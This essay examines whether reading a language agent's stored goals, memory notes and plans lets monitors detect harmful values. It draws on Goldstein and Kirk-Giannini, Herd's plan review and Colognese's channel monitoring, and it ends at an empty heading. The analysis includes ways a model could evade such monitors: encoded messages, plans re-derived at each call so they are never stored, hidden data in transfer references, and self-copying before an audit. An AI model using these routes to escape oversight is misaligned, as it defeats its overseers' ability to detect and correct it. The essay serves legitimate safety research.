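# Detecting harmful values by monitoring an AI agent's stored goals and plans

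## How an AI agent stores its goals, beliefs and plans

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, taking the result of each step into account before the next. Many current agents use a large language model to make decisions. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. Training sets the network's weights, which are numbers that no one can read as sentences. In ordinary use the weights do not change, and the model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so the program around it has to put any relevant earlier work into the new input. A language agent is an agent that calls a language model repeatedly and keeps goals, observations and plans as text between calls. All the text it keeps and reads back is its store.

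In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an agent's store as one or more files of ordinary sentences that play the roles of beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The surrounding program gives each sentence its role by determining when the model receives it and what happens to the model's output. They argue that this makes dangerous agents easy to detect, even if the monitor is a weaker AI system. Such a monitor is a language model that reads an agent's text and flags what looks harmful. How much it could learn from the text depends on what agents write down and how that text affects what they do.

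### One step of a generative agent

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take their main example from Smallville, the simulated town in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). The town is a game world whose 25 characters ran on gpt3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each character starts with a one-paragraph description, which the program splits at the semicolons and stores as the character's first memories. John Lin's first memories include his job at the pharmacy, his love of helping people, his wife and son, and his opinion of the old man next door.

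Everything that happens afterwards goes into the same list, the memory stream. Each entry contains a sentence, the time it was created and the time it was last used. The simplest entries are observations, such as "The refrigerator is empty".

One afternoon John comes home early and his son Eddy is walking around outside. The program writes this observation into John's stream. It cannot hand the whole stream to the model, because the stream is longer than the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once) and because irrelevant entries distract the model. So it gives every entry a score:

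score = α_recency · recency + α_importance · importance + α_relevance · relevance

Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the entry was last used. An unused entry keeps about 89 percent of its recency after a day and about 43 percent after a week. The model rates the importance of each event once, when the entry is new, on a scale from 1 (mundane) to 10 (extremely poignant); cleaning up a room gets a 2 and asking someone out on a date an 8. Relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to the current situation. The program turns both into lists of numbers (embeddings) and computes the cosine of the angle between them. It then rescales the three quantities to between 0 and 1, and Park and colleagues set all three weights α to 1. The program adds the highest-scoring entries that fit in the context window to the model's input.

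The program searches John's memory stream for his relationship with Eddy and what Eddy is doing. The model summarizes the results: Eddy is John's son, has a music composition to finish for a class, and likes to walk in the garden when he thinks about music. The program then sends the model John's description, the time, the observation and this summary, and asks whether John should react. The output is that John could ask Eddy about the composition. The program rewrites John's plan from that minute on and has the model write his opening line.

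An entry that ranks too low to be retrieved has no effect on that step, even though it is still in the store. A monitor that reads the full stream therefore reads much text that the model never received, and would also need the retrieval record to identify which sentences the model did receive.

Two slower processes add a different kind of text to the stream. One, which Park and colleagues call reflection, starts when the importance ratings of recent events sum to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. The model receives the 100 latest entries and proposes three questions about them. The program retrieves entries relevant to each question, and the model draws general conclusions from them, citing the supporting entries by number. For example, it concluded that a student named Klaus Mueller "is dedicated to his research on gentrification". The program adds these conclusions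 to the stream, where later reflections can build on them. The stream therefore accumulates statements about the agent's character that no person wrote.

Agents need plans because a model that picks the best action for each moment repeats itself. Without a plan, Klaus ate lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. So each day the model drafts an agenda of five to eight items, then divides it into hourly blocks and those into blocks of 5 to 15 minutes. The agent stores these plans in the stream with its observations and reflections, and selects from all three to fill the model's input.

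*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) proposes that an agent believes something when its memory stream contains a declarative sentence to that effect, and desires something when the stream contains a sentence of the form "You desire that ...". Its example is a character whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and who then invited guests and prepared for it. Stored descriptions can be less clear than this. John Lin's has no such labels. It lists that he "loves to help people" alongside the names of his neighbours, and a reader has to judge whether that is a goal.

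### What agents store in 2026

According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use the Smallville scoring, and coding agents still manage their own memory through memory files. These files have changed the mix of stored text, so a working agent's store now holds instructions from people, notes by the model, task lists, logs, and messages from other agents.

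People write an agent's instruction files. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, starts each session with an empty context window and then loads files named CLAUDE.md, in which users or their employers set out build commands, conventions and standing rules. Anthropic says the model treats these files as "context, not enforced configuration". If two instructions conflict, the model may follow either one. To block an action entirely, Anthropic recommends a settings rule or a hook, which is a command that runs at a fixed point regardless of the model's output.

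Some agents also store a persona in a file. OpenClaw is an agent program that people run on their own machines. Its *Agent workspace* lists SOUL.md for "persona, tone, and boundaries", a second file for operating instructions, and a third for the user's preferences and relationships. OpenClaw loads all three in every session. If an OpenClaw agent's values are written down anywhere, they are probably in SOUL.md.

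In Claude Code, the model writes its own memory notes. This feature is on by default in local sessions, and Anthropic distinguishes four types of note: facts about the user, corrections and approaches the user has confirmed, ongoing work and deadlines, and pointers to information elsewhere. An index file lists the notes. Only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index load at the start of a session, whichever limit comes first, and the model opens individual notes when it needs them. The model's own choices therefore determine much of what it retrieves, whereas Smallville used a scoring formula. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar feature, which was off by default at launch. OpenAI's *Memories* describes it as a store of preferences, recurring workflows and known pitfalls, and advises teams to keep any rule that must always apply in an instruction file or checked-in documentation.

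Developers who build their own agents can give them a memory tool. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes one in which the model sends requests to view, create, edit, rename or delete files in a directory called /memories, and the developer's application carries them out and returns the results. This suits monitoring well because every change passes through code that the developer controls, so the developer can keep copies of notes that the model later deletes. For long software projects, Anthropic suggests that the model create a progress log and a feature checklist in the first session, then read them at the start of each later session and update them at the end.

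The word "log" can refer to either a raw log or a condensed note. A raw log is a full, step-by-step record of an earlier episode. A condensed note is a short lesson, rule or preference distilled from earlier episodes. The template in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* describes the agent's daily notes as "raw logs of what happened", but the agent writes those notes itself and chooses what to include. OpenClaw keeps the transcripts, which are raw logs in the strict sense, in a separate database outside the workspace. Claude Code deletes transcripts after a retention period but keeps the memory notes, so someone who inspects the store months later may find a lesson but no record of the episode it came from.

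Messages from outside can enter an agent's store. In Anthropic's Claude Code, several sessions can work as a team, claiming tasks from a shared list and sending each other direct messages. If a session saves one of these messages, its store contains text that neither its user nor its own model wrote.

### When a chain of thought counts as stored

A model often writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. This text belongs to the store only if the program saves it and feeds it to the model again in a later call. Suppose a coding agent writes a page of reasoning about a failing test, then adds "login test fails, fix the date format next" to its progress log. The next session starts from the line in the log, without the page of reasoning. If the program archives the page but never returns it to the model, a monitor can still read it as a record of what happened,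 but the page cannot influence what the agent does next.

Anthropic's memory tool moves some of a model's reasoning into storage. When a developer switches it on, the system adds an instruction to the model's input to record "status / progress / thoughts etc" and to expect an interruption at any moment. The model then selects which parts of its reasoning to store. Compaction is similarly selective. The server replaces an overlong conversation with a summary, and anything the summary omits is no longer in the agent's input.

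### Older agents with explicit goals

Programmers gave software explicit beliefs and goals long before language models existed. The usual framework is the belief-desire-intention model, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) outlines an agent that has beliefs about the state of the world, for instance as probabilities, and desires, for instance as a ranking of possible future states. The agent forms intentions from its beliefs and desires, acts on them, and updates its beliefs based on the results. In the 1990s the computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed this model into a formal logic and a software design.

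An agent of that design stores its beliefs and goals as symbols in a data structure. A programmer supplies a library of plans, each with a trigger and a condition. A fixed program runs in a loop. It reads new events, finds the plans whose trigger and condition match, commits to one as an intention, executes its next action, and drops any intention that has succeeded or become impossible.

An agent of this older type might manage a household's budget. One of its plans might be to cancel any subscription that nobody has used for 60 days if the account falls below 500 euros. The program gives every term in this rule a single meaning, which makes formal checking possible. A model checker is a tool that works through every state a program can reach. If the agent has few enough possible states to search, the checker can either prove that the agent never chooses to cancel the health insurance or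 produce a sequence of events in which it does. The proof covers only the agent's choices given its beliefs, so if its record of who uses which subscription is wrong, it can still cancel one that someone uses.

The drawback of this certainty is that the agent can do only what somebody programmed. Park and colleagues make the same criticism of related architectures in older game characters, which matched each situation to a hand-written procedure and could not produce new ones.

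If the same family used a language agent, its instruction file might say, "Keep our spending under 3,000 euros a month, and don't cut anything that matters to the children." No code defines what matters to the children, so the model interprets the phrase using its weights, and another model might interpret it differently. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide to that program from the research group Bau Lab, says there is "no compilation step, no schema", only text files that shape behaviour. A model checker would have no rule to work through, so it would have to cover the network's response to every text that might reach it, which no one can do for a large language model. Andreas notes that a highly structured agent has particular components for its beliefs and desires, whereas the pieces of a single large neural network are harder to separate. A language agent combines explicit written sentences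 with an entangled network that reads them.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the network stays opaque. They compare it to the neurons that underlie a person's planning. No one can read those neurons either, but people routinely explain one another's actions by their beliefs and desires.

### Goals, plans and values

The budget agent's store might contain a goal and a plan. The goal is the family's sentence about 3,000 euros, which describes an outcome. The plan is a sequence of actions the model wrote to reach it: compare electricity tariffs, cancel unused subscriptions, and move the remaining money into savings. Both are text, and anyone with access to the files can locate them.

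A value is a lasting tendency to choose some outcomes over others, whether or not anyone has written it down. Here, a harmful value is one that favours harmful outcomes. Suppose training has left the model with a leaning towards one particular bank. For the last item of its plan, the agent can choose between an account that pays 3 percent interest and one at the favoured bank that pays 2 percent. It picks the 2 percent account every month, and the family loses money because of a harmful value that no file mentions. The same tendency could also be stored as text, for example if someone with access to the persona file had added "always use this bank".

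### Faithfulness and completeness

How much a reader can learn from the budget agent's files depends partly on faithfulness, which is how far the text causes the behaviour it appears to explain. Suppose a stored note reads "Cancelled the film subscription because nobody had watched anything since March". An experimenter can test the note by rerunning the agent from the same starting point and changing only the viewing record, so that it shows the children watching something every evening. If the agent now keeps the subscription, the reason in the note made a difference. If it cancels anyway and writes some other justification, the note was not a faithful account. The experimenter can test the spending goal in the same way, by raising the limit to 4,000 euros and checking whether the cuts stop.

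Completeness is the extent to which the text includes everything that drives the agent's behaviour. The budget agent's store is incomplete because it leaves out the sentence about the bank, even if every sentence it does contain is faithful. A store can also be complete without being entirely faithful. If the persona file included the sentence about the bank, the store could be complete and still contain lines that don't affect behaviour, such as a promise to put school costs first that could be deleted without changing what the agent does.

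The two defects cause a monitor to make different mistakes. If the text is unfaithful, the monitor may raise an alarm over a harmful-sounding sentence that has no effect on the agent's behavior, or approve a harmless plan that the agent will not follow. If the text is incomplete, the monitor can read every line correctly and still miss the pattern involving the bank, which anyone who reviewed the account statements would notice within a few months.

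Completeness is also the harder of the two to test, because an experimenter can delete a stored sentence and see whether behaviour changes, but can't do this for an influence that was never written down. A partial test is to run a second model with the same files. If it puts the savings into the 3 percent account, something outside the files drove the first model's choice. If both models pick the favoured bank, the result is ambiguous, because they may have learned the same preference in training. Smallville provides a harmless example of an influence missing from the store. Park and colleagues found that their characters talked too formally, although John Lin's description, for instance, contains nothing about formal speech. They traced the formality to the training of the underlying model.

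## The case that readable goals make dangerous agents easy to detect

In August 2023, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini published an argument about the risk that people lose control of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as an agent that can make and effectively pursue complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. Such an agent would be dangerous if it sought power, for example by acquiring money, computers or influence that its owners never meant it to have. They argue that people could detect a dangerous language agent and switch it off, because it would store its goals and plans in ordinary sentences.

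Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast language agents with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a network's weights to earn more of a numerical reward. In a 2022 experiment, researchers trained such an agent to open chests with keys in a game with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a game with few chests and many keys, it collected keys as a goal in its own right. The network contained no sentence about keys, so the researchers learned of this goal only by changing the game and watching. A language agent would have the goal "open the chests" written in its file, and its plan would list collecting keys as a step. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect it to stop collecting keys once it had enough, and anyone reading the file could tell the goal from the step.

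### From stored sentences to goals and plans

The first premise is that the program enforces the role of each stored sentence. From this, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini infer that a reader can learn what an agent is pursuing, and how, by reading its memory. Their inference doesn't require the agent to have a mind, only to behave as though it had beliefs and desires.

They explain why the opaque network doesn't undermine the inference by using a distinction from the philosophy of mind between personal and subpersonal processes. Wanting a promotion and planning to ask for one are personal processes, which belong to the whole person and which other people can understand as reasons. The neural firing that produces the plan is subpersonal. In a language agent, the stored beliefs, desires and plans are personal, while the model's computations are subpersonal. They concede that language agents may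 do little for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a network compute. But they claim that safety work can avoid this problem, as the law does when investigators detect hiring discrimination or police misuse of force by asking the people involved what they did and why.

The legal comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because an employer who rejected applicants for their surnames would be unlikely to write that down. An investigator would have to compare the employer's stated reasons with who got the jobs. Explanations are useful in such a case mainly because someone can check them against what the employer did.

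Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a testable prediction about GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. When GPT-4 lists the pros and cons of a plan, they expect the list to correlate reliably with the changes it would make to the plan in different circumstances. This is a claim of faithfulness, and one way to test it would be to rerun the budget agent with a changed viewing record. They report no experiment on it, and other researchers had already found models whose written reasoning left out what had influenced the answer.

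### A weaker model as the reader

The second premise is that AI systems less capable than an AGI could read the agent's goals and plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give little argument for it. Presumably they think that judging a plan takes less ability than devising one. A monitor that could not have designed a break-in at a data centre can still recognise the sentence "copy yourself to an outside server before Friday's audit" as alarming.

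Readable goals plausibly make dangerous agents easy to detect when the wording names the harm, but less so when the harm depends on a fact the monitor lacks. If an agent that manages a budget plans to "cancel the 9-euro monthly fee for the hallway sensor", a monitor would have to check whether the sensor detects carbon monoxide, unless it already had that information.

Their most concrete proposal is to check each plan before the agent acts on it. A model like GPT-4 would grade the plan for how well it serves the goal and how dangerous it is. If the plan failed, the program would automatically stop the agent from acting, and people would investigate the model that wrote it. This is better than reading logs afterwards because it can prevent the damage, but it also makes false alarms matter more, since each one halts useful work.

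They suggest two further precautions. One is to keep the underlying model at about the level of GPT-4 and improve agents through longer memories, faster reasoning and better ways of acting on the world, so that the planner never becomes much more capable than the checker. Developers have since put much stronger models into their agents. The other precaution is to run, say, ten instances of the model and let the agent act only if all ten produce the same plan. This would filter out chance errors, but it would do little about the budget agent's bias towards one bank, because all ten instances have the same weights and would probably choose that bank.

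A monitor also has to connect the relevant sentences, as one of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's examples illustrates. They imagine a language agent in charge of a submersible that mines the seabed, out of contact with any human. It meets an unknown form of life that behaves intelligently and suffers from the mining. They accept that the agent might well carry on, though they doubt that it is more likely to do so than a person would be. They think its conduct would probably remain interpretable, because it would still write down how it planned to reach its goals. Suppose the plan reads "work the eastern field until the hold is full". That sentence looks harmless by itself, and a monitor would detect the danger only if it also read the observation about the creatures and counted harm to them as a reason to stop. With no radio link, the monitor would have to be on board and able to halt the digging.

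### How much detection is worth

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quantify their case by revising an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. His 2021 report on power-seeking AI breaks the path to catastrophe into a series of propositions and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assume that someone builds AGI and use only the last four propositions. Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for these gives 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.0988, or about a 10 percent chance of catastrophe.

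They judge that language agents lower the first and third probabilities "very substantially" and the second "moderately", and they try two numerical readings of these terms. Under the reading with larger reductions, "very substantially" means dividing the probability by ten and "moderately" means halving it. Under the other, "very substantially" means halving the probability and "moderately" means cutting it by a quarter.

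| Proposition, given AGI and the rows above | Carlsmith | Larger revision | Smaller revision | Detection alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that rarely seeks power is much harder to build than equally capable AGI that seeks it more often | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
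| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% | about 1% |

The larger revision lowers the risk two-hundredfold and the smaller one about fivefold. They summarize the reduction as roughly tenfold. They present the figures as illustrations and say it is difficult to assign precise probabilities.

Most of the reduction in the larger revision is unrelated to monitoring. The first two probabilities fall because people can tell a language agent what to do in plain words and add constraints such as "Do not harm humans". Detection affects only the third row, because reading the store makes it easier to find and disable agents that seek power. The last column shows the effect of detection alone by cutting the third probability tenfold and leaving the others at Carlsmith's values: 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.00988,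 or about 1 percent. This calculation is ours, not Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's. If detection only halved the third probability, the result would be about 4.9 percent. The result therefore depends on the size of that reduction, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have no measurement to support either value.

Even perfect monitoring can't lower the third probability tenfold unless at least nine-tenths of the danger comes from agents that someone monitors. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect language agents to be common because they are more capable than their rivals and easier to use, and because governments, companies and consumers prefer systems they can understand. The spread of products such as Claude Code supports their prediction that language agents would be widely used. But someone also has to read the agents' stored goals and plans, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say less about who would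 do that.

The reduction in risk also has to hold across repeated cases. A monitor that misses one dangerous agent in ten lowers the risk tenfold if there is only ever one such agent. If there are ten, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets past is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. This isn't the probability of a catastrophe, because an agent that gets past the monitor might still fail to do much harm. But a detection rate per agent can't simply be substituted for the third row. The difference matters more over long periods. In a later exchange with critics in *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider failures of alignment over thousands of years.

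None of these figures covers people who deliberately give an agent a harmful goal. Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, accepts that written goals make agents easier to direct, but argues that this would also help terrorists, criminal organisations and rogue states. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replies that the original claim was only about loss of control. He adds that the right comparison is between a world with language agents and one without them. Better surveillance, for instance, would come from progress in computer vision with or without language agents. To make his case, Yum would have to show that the extra misuse outweighs the reduced risk of losing control.

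In cases of deliberate misuse, the harmful goal is probably written in plain words, which makes it very easy to detect, but the person with access to the file may be the one who wrote it. A company that runs the model on its own servers could check the text that passes through. If someone runs both the model and the agent on private hardware, no outsider sees that text.

### Stored words that mean the opposite

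When the two philosophers posted their paper on an online forum in 2023, a commenter objected to the first premise, arguing that English words inside an agent need not mean what they mean in English. The commenter's example was a deliberately perverse modification of BabyAGI, a small program that keeps a list of tasks and calls a language model to work through them. Suppose a programmer wraps the task list in a function that stores the opposite of each task and changes it back when the agent retrieves it. Given the task "Write a poem about existential risk", the agent would store "Do not write a poem about existential risk" and then write the poem. A monitor that read the stored tasks literally would be wrong about every one of them.

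The reply claimed that for any particular language agent, someone can use the architecture to translate the stored sentences into what they mean for that agent. It conceded that a reader has to know the architecture, and it did not claim that stored sentences always have their ordinary meaning. In the perverse design the translation is "reverse every task", and once the monitor has it, the file is as informative as before.

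This works for the commenter's example because the reversal is a line of code. An engineer can read the function, see that it applies to every task, and add the rule to the monitor. The monitor then needs access to the agent's program as well as its store, which seems a small requirement for a company that monitors its own agents.

It is much less clear that the reply works when the interpreter is a language model. Even without the wrapper, training could produce a model that treats "Do not write the poem" in a task list as an instruction to write it. This agent could have the same code and files as a normal agent and do the opposite, because their weights differ. The translation is therefore not in the code. If "architecture" includes the weights, the translation is somewhere in the architecture, but nobody can read it out, as the philosophers' own account of subpersonal processes implies.

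Testers could also look for an unusual interpretation of a stored goal by asking the model what the sentence means. But the answer comes from the same weights under different conditions, and a model might explain a sentence correctly in conversation and treat it differently in a task list. Testers could instead give the agent tasks and watch what it does. This would reveal a blanket reversal of meaning on the first task, but might miss a narrower quirk. Suppose the model takes "keep our savings safe" in the usual sense for small sums, but as a reason to use its favoured bank once the balance exceeds 50,000 euros. Testers would find this only if they happened to try a balance that large, and no finite set of tests rules out every such condition.

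The ordinary reading is a good bet because of the model's training rather than its architecture. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on this when they expect an agent told to put red Lego bricks on top of blue ones to do so, and not just flip the red ones over. Another participant in the forum discussion similarly suggested that the translation might be simple in terms of human meanings. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* defends the more cautious position that the words of AI systems could have contents foreign to us, fixed in ways foreign to us, though people could still find ways to communicate with such systems.

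So the reply doesn't fully support the first premise. The program controls when a sentence reaches the model, but the sentence's effect depends on the model's weights. Stored sentences mostly function according to their ordinary English meaning, but this is an empirical regularity that could be stronger in some models than in others. In the same exchange, the philosophers agreed that their claims about the safety of language agents would need empirical verification.

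### Review before the agent acts

Others proposed similar uses of readable plans in 2023 and worked out some of the details that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini only sketch. Seth Herd, who writes about the safety of language agents, calls his version internal independent review. When the agent has a plan, the program gives it to a new instance of a language model with a fixed set of questions, including how likely the plan is to achieve the agent's goals and what its worst possible side effect is.

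If the answer for the budget agent is that the family could lose its health insurance, the program asks more instances of the model how likely that is, varying the wording of the question, and averages their ratings. It can then have the model revise the plan to take this danger into account. If the estimated harm is too severe and too likely, the program asks a human.

Herd compares the agent to a committee and the reviewer to an outsider who has not been part of the discussion. The new instance is independent in that it hasn't seen the text that led the planner to its conclusion. If it is the same model, though, it has the same weights, so it is equally able but probably shares the planner's leanings. The grader that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe may be weaker than the planner, so it could miss a danger that the planner was clever enough to create. Herd recommends mixing different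 models, which helps with the problem of shared leanings if the models' training differed enough.

Herd expects developers to adopt such reviews because they add little expense. Developers have to check plans anyway, since an agent that follows bad plans wastes money, and they can add questions about harm to the same check. His later post, *System 2 Alignment*, extends this reasoning to other methods, which it groups into review, deliberation and thought management. Developers will probably build these to make agents more capable, and can then reuse them for safety. Herd acknowledges that commercial incentives also work against strict review, because developers will want to avoid a reviewer that uses a lot of computing and vetoes too many plans.

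The reviewer also has weaknesses. If a plan's text includes claims that it is very safe and beneficial, those claims may influence the model reading it. Language models also have blind spots, although Herd thinks more elaborate questioning can cover some of them. He cites an arithmetic puzzle on which GPT-4's success rate rose from 4 to 74 percent when a program had it generate and evaluate several lines of reasoning. Finally, the review serves safety only if some of the agent's goals concern safety. If the family's file mentions only spending, a plan that saves money but harms the children could score well.

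Herd doesn't consider internal review reliable enough to let an agent run unsupervised. He also wants outside reviewers to read the agent's text, and expects them to need AI assistance. He guesses that an agent near human ability would go through hundreds to millions of prompts and responses to develop one useful plan.

### Watching every channel between model calls

Herd checks finished plans, while Colognese (2023), in *Aligned AI via monitoring objectives in AutoGPT-like systems*, looks at everything that passes between model calls. AutoGPT is an early language agent that chains many calls together to carry out a larger task. An information channel, in Colognese's terms, is any route by which text travels from one call to another, or to a memory or a tool. An overseer, either a person or a language model, would watch all of these channels for signs of a harmful objective and shut the system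 down before it achieved that objective.

The proposal assumes that a single model call cannot successfully pursue an objective. Colognese reasons that an agent has to act, observe the result and adjust before it can bring about a particular outcome in the world. This takes many calls, and each needs information about the objective. That information must therefore pass through a channel at some point, even if only in the user's first prompt. If this is right, a monitor with access to every channel is guaranteed to receive information about the agent's objective. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument doesn't provide this guarantee.

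The guarantee holds only if the monitor reads every channel that can carry the agent's objective. In the agents of 2026, a monitor that reads only the goal file could miss an objective carried in a memory note, a message from another session or the summary that replaces an overlong conversation.

Even then the text may be hard to read. Colognese gives two reasons why the objective might be encoded when it passes through a channel. The first is efficiency. GPT-4 appeared able to compress a prompt into text a person couldn't follow and then expand it again. Training the whole system for better results could encourage it to communicate this way. Colognese suspects that such systems will need this kind of training to stay competitive, so the pressure to compress would be hard to avoid.

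The second reason is the difficulty of deception. A call that produced a deceptive plan would also have to write a prompt that looked innocent to the overseer but led later calls to pursue the same hidden objective. Colognese thinks this would be difficult to do consistently unless the underlying model was deceptive from the start. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini likewise argue that it would be very difficult for the model inside a language agent to secretly promote its own goals.

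The assumption about single calls is weaker than it was in 2023. It is most convincing for a call that returns a few sentences. A model that can write pages of reasoning and issue a series of commands within one call can get much further towards an objective, and the text it produces may never enter the store.

Also, even if every call needs the objective, the objective doesn't have to pass through a channel, because every call to the same model uses the same weights, and these can hold it. The budget agent can choose its favoured bank in January and again in February without leaving itself a note, because the preference is already in the weights.

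## The case that harmful values need never be written down

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a more serious version of the budget agent's unwritten preference, in which the language model inside an agent has its own goals and uses the agent to pursue them. They think the design of a language agent makes this very difficult. The model isn't told that its outputs drive an agent, so it has no incentive to give misleading answers and no understanding of how different answers would steer the agent. The model's weights also stay fixed while the agent runs, so it could follow a long-term plan only by saving it in the agent's memory, where the plan would not be secret.

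When a commenter on their post disagreed, the philosophers asked the commenter to imagine being GPT-4. Hundreds of thousands of people send it prompts every day, and it forgets each one. Now and then a prompt asks how someone with certain beliefs and desires would act, or how important some sentences are. To misuse the agent, the philosophers argued, the model would have to deduce that these prompts come from an agent that can act in the world, and then form a plan for manipulating it. It would also have to store the plan where a later call would find it and an outside observer would not. The commenter thought a capable model could manage the deduction and the planning, and might not need to store the plan at all.

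### What the model knows about its situation

The commenter argued that a model could tell from its input that it is running inside an agent's loop. Suppose the input contains a hard problem and a list of failed ideas, with the reasons they failed. If those are exactly the ideas the model would have tried first, some program has probably been running the same model on the same problem.

By 2026 a model rarely has to infer that its outputs lead to actions. Smallville's program asked gpt3.5-turbo about a character in the third person, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had that arrangement in mind. Developers now address the model as the agent, as the instruction in Anthropic's memory tool does. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and looks for hidden behaviour in other models. Its instructions describe this job, and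 the surrounding program keeps prompting it to continue until it has generated 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The commenter also argued that any agent capable enough to be worrying must have learned from a great deal of experience, including its own problem-solving. That experience has to go into either the weights or the prompts, and either way the model learns which outputs steer the agent. Developers have since put much of this experience into the weights. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it had trained codex-1, the model behind the first version of Codex, by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, and other developers train coding agents in similar ways.

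If a training task is long enough for the model to leave itself notes, training rewards notes that guide its later calls well. The model therefore learns to write such notes, a skill Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected it to lack. Learning this skill doesn't by itself give the model a harmful aim.

In a parallel discussion in 2023, someone predicted that people would train special versions of language models for agent work. Kirk-Giannini answered that a model trained to behave like an agent and then left to act on its own is quite different from a language agent of the Smallville kind. He added that even if some language agents are no safer than their rivals, the argument requires only that there are safer ways of building one. This is a reasonable defence of the design, but it gives less support to the estimate of reduced risk. That estimate relied on language agents becoming common, and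 the ones that have become common run on models that developers trained for agent work.

The weights still normally stay fixed while an agent runs, so one of the original premises has held up well. The remaining question is whether the agent has to store a plan.

### Plans worked out afresh at each call

The commenter accepted that a model with fixed weights can probably store information only in visible form, but proposed a way around storing the plan. Suppose an input X leads the model to form a plan P. The model can then add notes and results to its input as it goes, provided that the altered input, X′, would lead it to form much the same plan again. If f stands for the function from inputs to plans that the weights compute, the condition is

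f(X) = P and f(X′) ≈ P,

where P appears in neither X nor X′. The commenter also suggested a motive. Human feedback during training has probably taught the model that it isn't supposed to state certain kinds of plan out loud.

In the budget agent's case, X might contain the family's goal, January's balance and a list of savings accounts. The model moves the surplus to its favoured bank and writes "Moved 400 euros to savings" in its log. February's input, X′, contains that note and a new balance, and leads to the same choice. An investigator who searched the store in mid-February would find the goal and the transfer recorded accurately. They wouldn't find a plan to keep using the favoured bank, because no such plan existed between the two calls.

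The commenter didn't discuss this trick's limits. If each call independently has a 95 percent chance of arriving at the same plan, the model would choose the favoured bank about eleven times over twelve months, and the occasional lapse would hardly matter. But a scheme that fails if any one of twenty successive calls departs from it would have only about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of surviving. Harmful values that act afresh in each decision therefore don't need to be written down, but a plan that depends on every one of many steps probably does.

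Some plots also depend on facts that the agent can't work out in a later call. If it has copied itself to one of several outside servers, it must identify that server and supply the password to use the copy. The same weights might make the same arbitrary choice twice, so the agent could pick a server that it would pick again. It could also leave the information outside the store, such as in the reference line of a bank transfer, and read it later. A monitor with access only to the store would miss that, though Colognese's overseer, which watches every channel between calls and tools, would at least receive the text.

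### Dennett's chess program

Another commenter asked how much text could capture of a person's real beliefs and desires, since people hold them in their synapses as well as in writing. The philosophers replied by pointing to the language-of-thought approach, which holds that human thinking itself works on sentence-like symbols in the brain. The classic statement of this view is Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975). Daniel Dennett's review of that book, reprinted as *A Cure for the Common Code?* (1978), contains a counterexample that closely fits language agents.

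Dennett heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program because "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful for predicting that program's play, since an opponent could expect to chase its queen around the board. The rival program contained explicit representations at many levels, but according to Dennett none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerged from how the program worked.

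Dennett doesn't specify the mechanism, but the program could, for example, score each position partly by how many squares its pieces attack. A queen in the middle of an empty board attacks 27 squares and a knight attacks 8, so moves that bring the queen into the open would tend to score well. Someone who read the code would find a rule about attacked squares but none about queens. The program also wouldn't need to store its policy between moves, because it would compute the policy's effects again from each new position, just as the budget agent arrives at its favoured bank again each month.

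A patient reader could work out the chess program's tendency from its code. The corresponding part of a language agent is its weights, which nobody can read in this way. The agent's files are more like a record of the moves played so far, so they contain evidence of a tendency only after the agent has acted on it a few times.

Dennett's earlier paper, *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975), describes the opposite problem, in which a person has the sentence but not the belief. Dennett imagines surgeons who write "I have an older brother living in Cleveland" directly into a man's brain. When asked whether he has siblings, the man says he has a brother in Cleveland. When asked the brother's name, he either realises with surprise that he has no brother, or insists that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. Dennett concludes that the surgeons have failed to give him the belief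 in either case, because a belief has to fit with many others and with what the person goes on to say and do.

Someone could easily add "The family has a second savings account" to the budget agent's notes. The agent might repeat the sentence when asked about savings and still leave the account out of every balance it draws up. *AI Wellbeing* holds that an agent believes whatever its memory stream asserts, so by its criterion the agent believes the account exists, though by Dennett's it doesn't. Dennett's criterion would be better for predicting the agent's behaviour, but applying it means watching what the agent does as well as reading its notes.

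### What explicit storage can still claim

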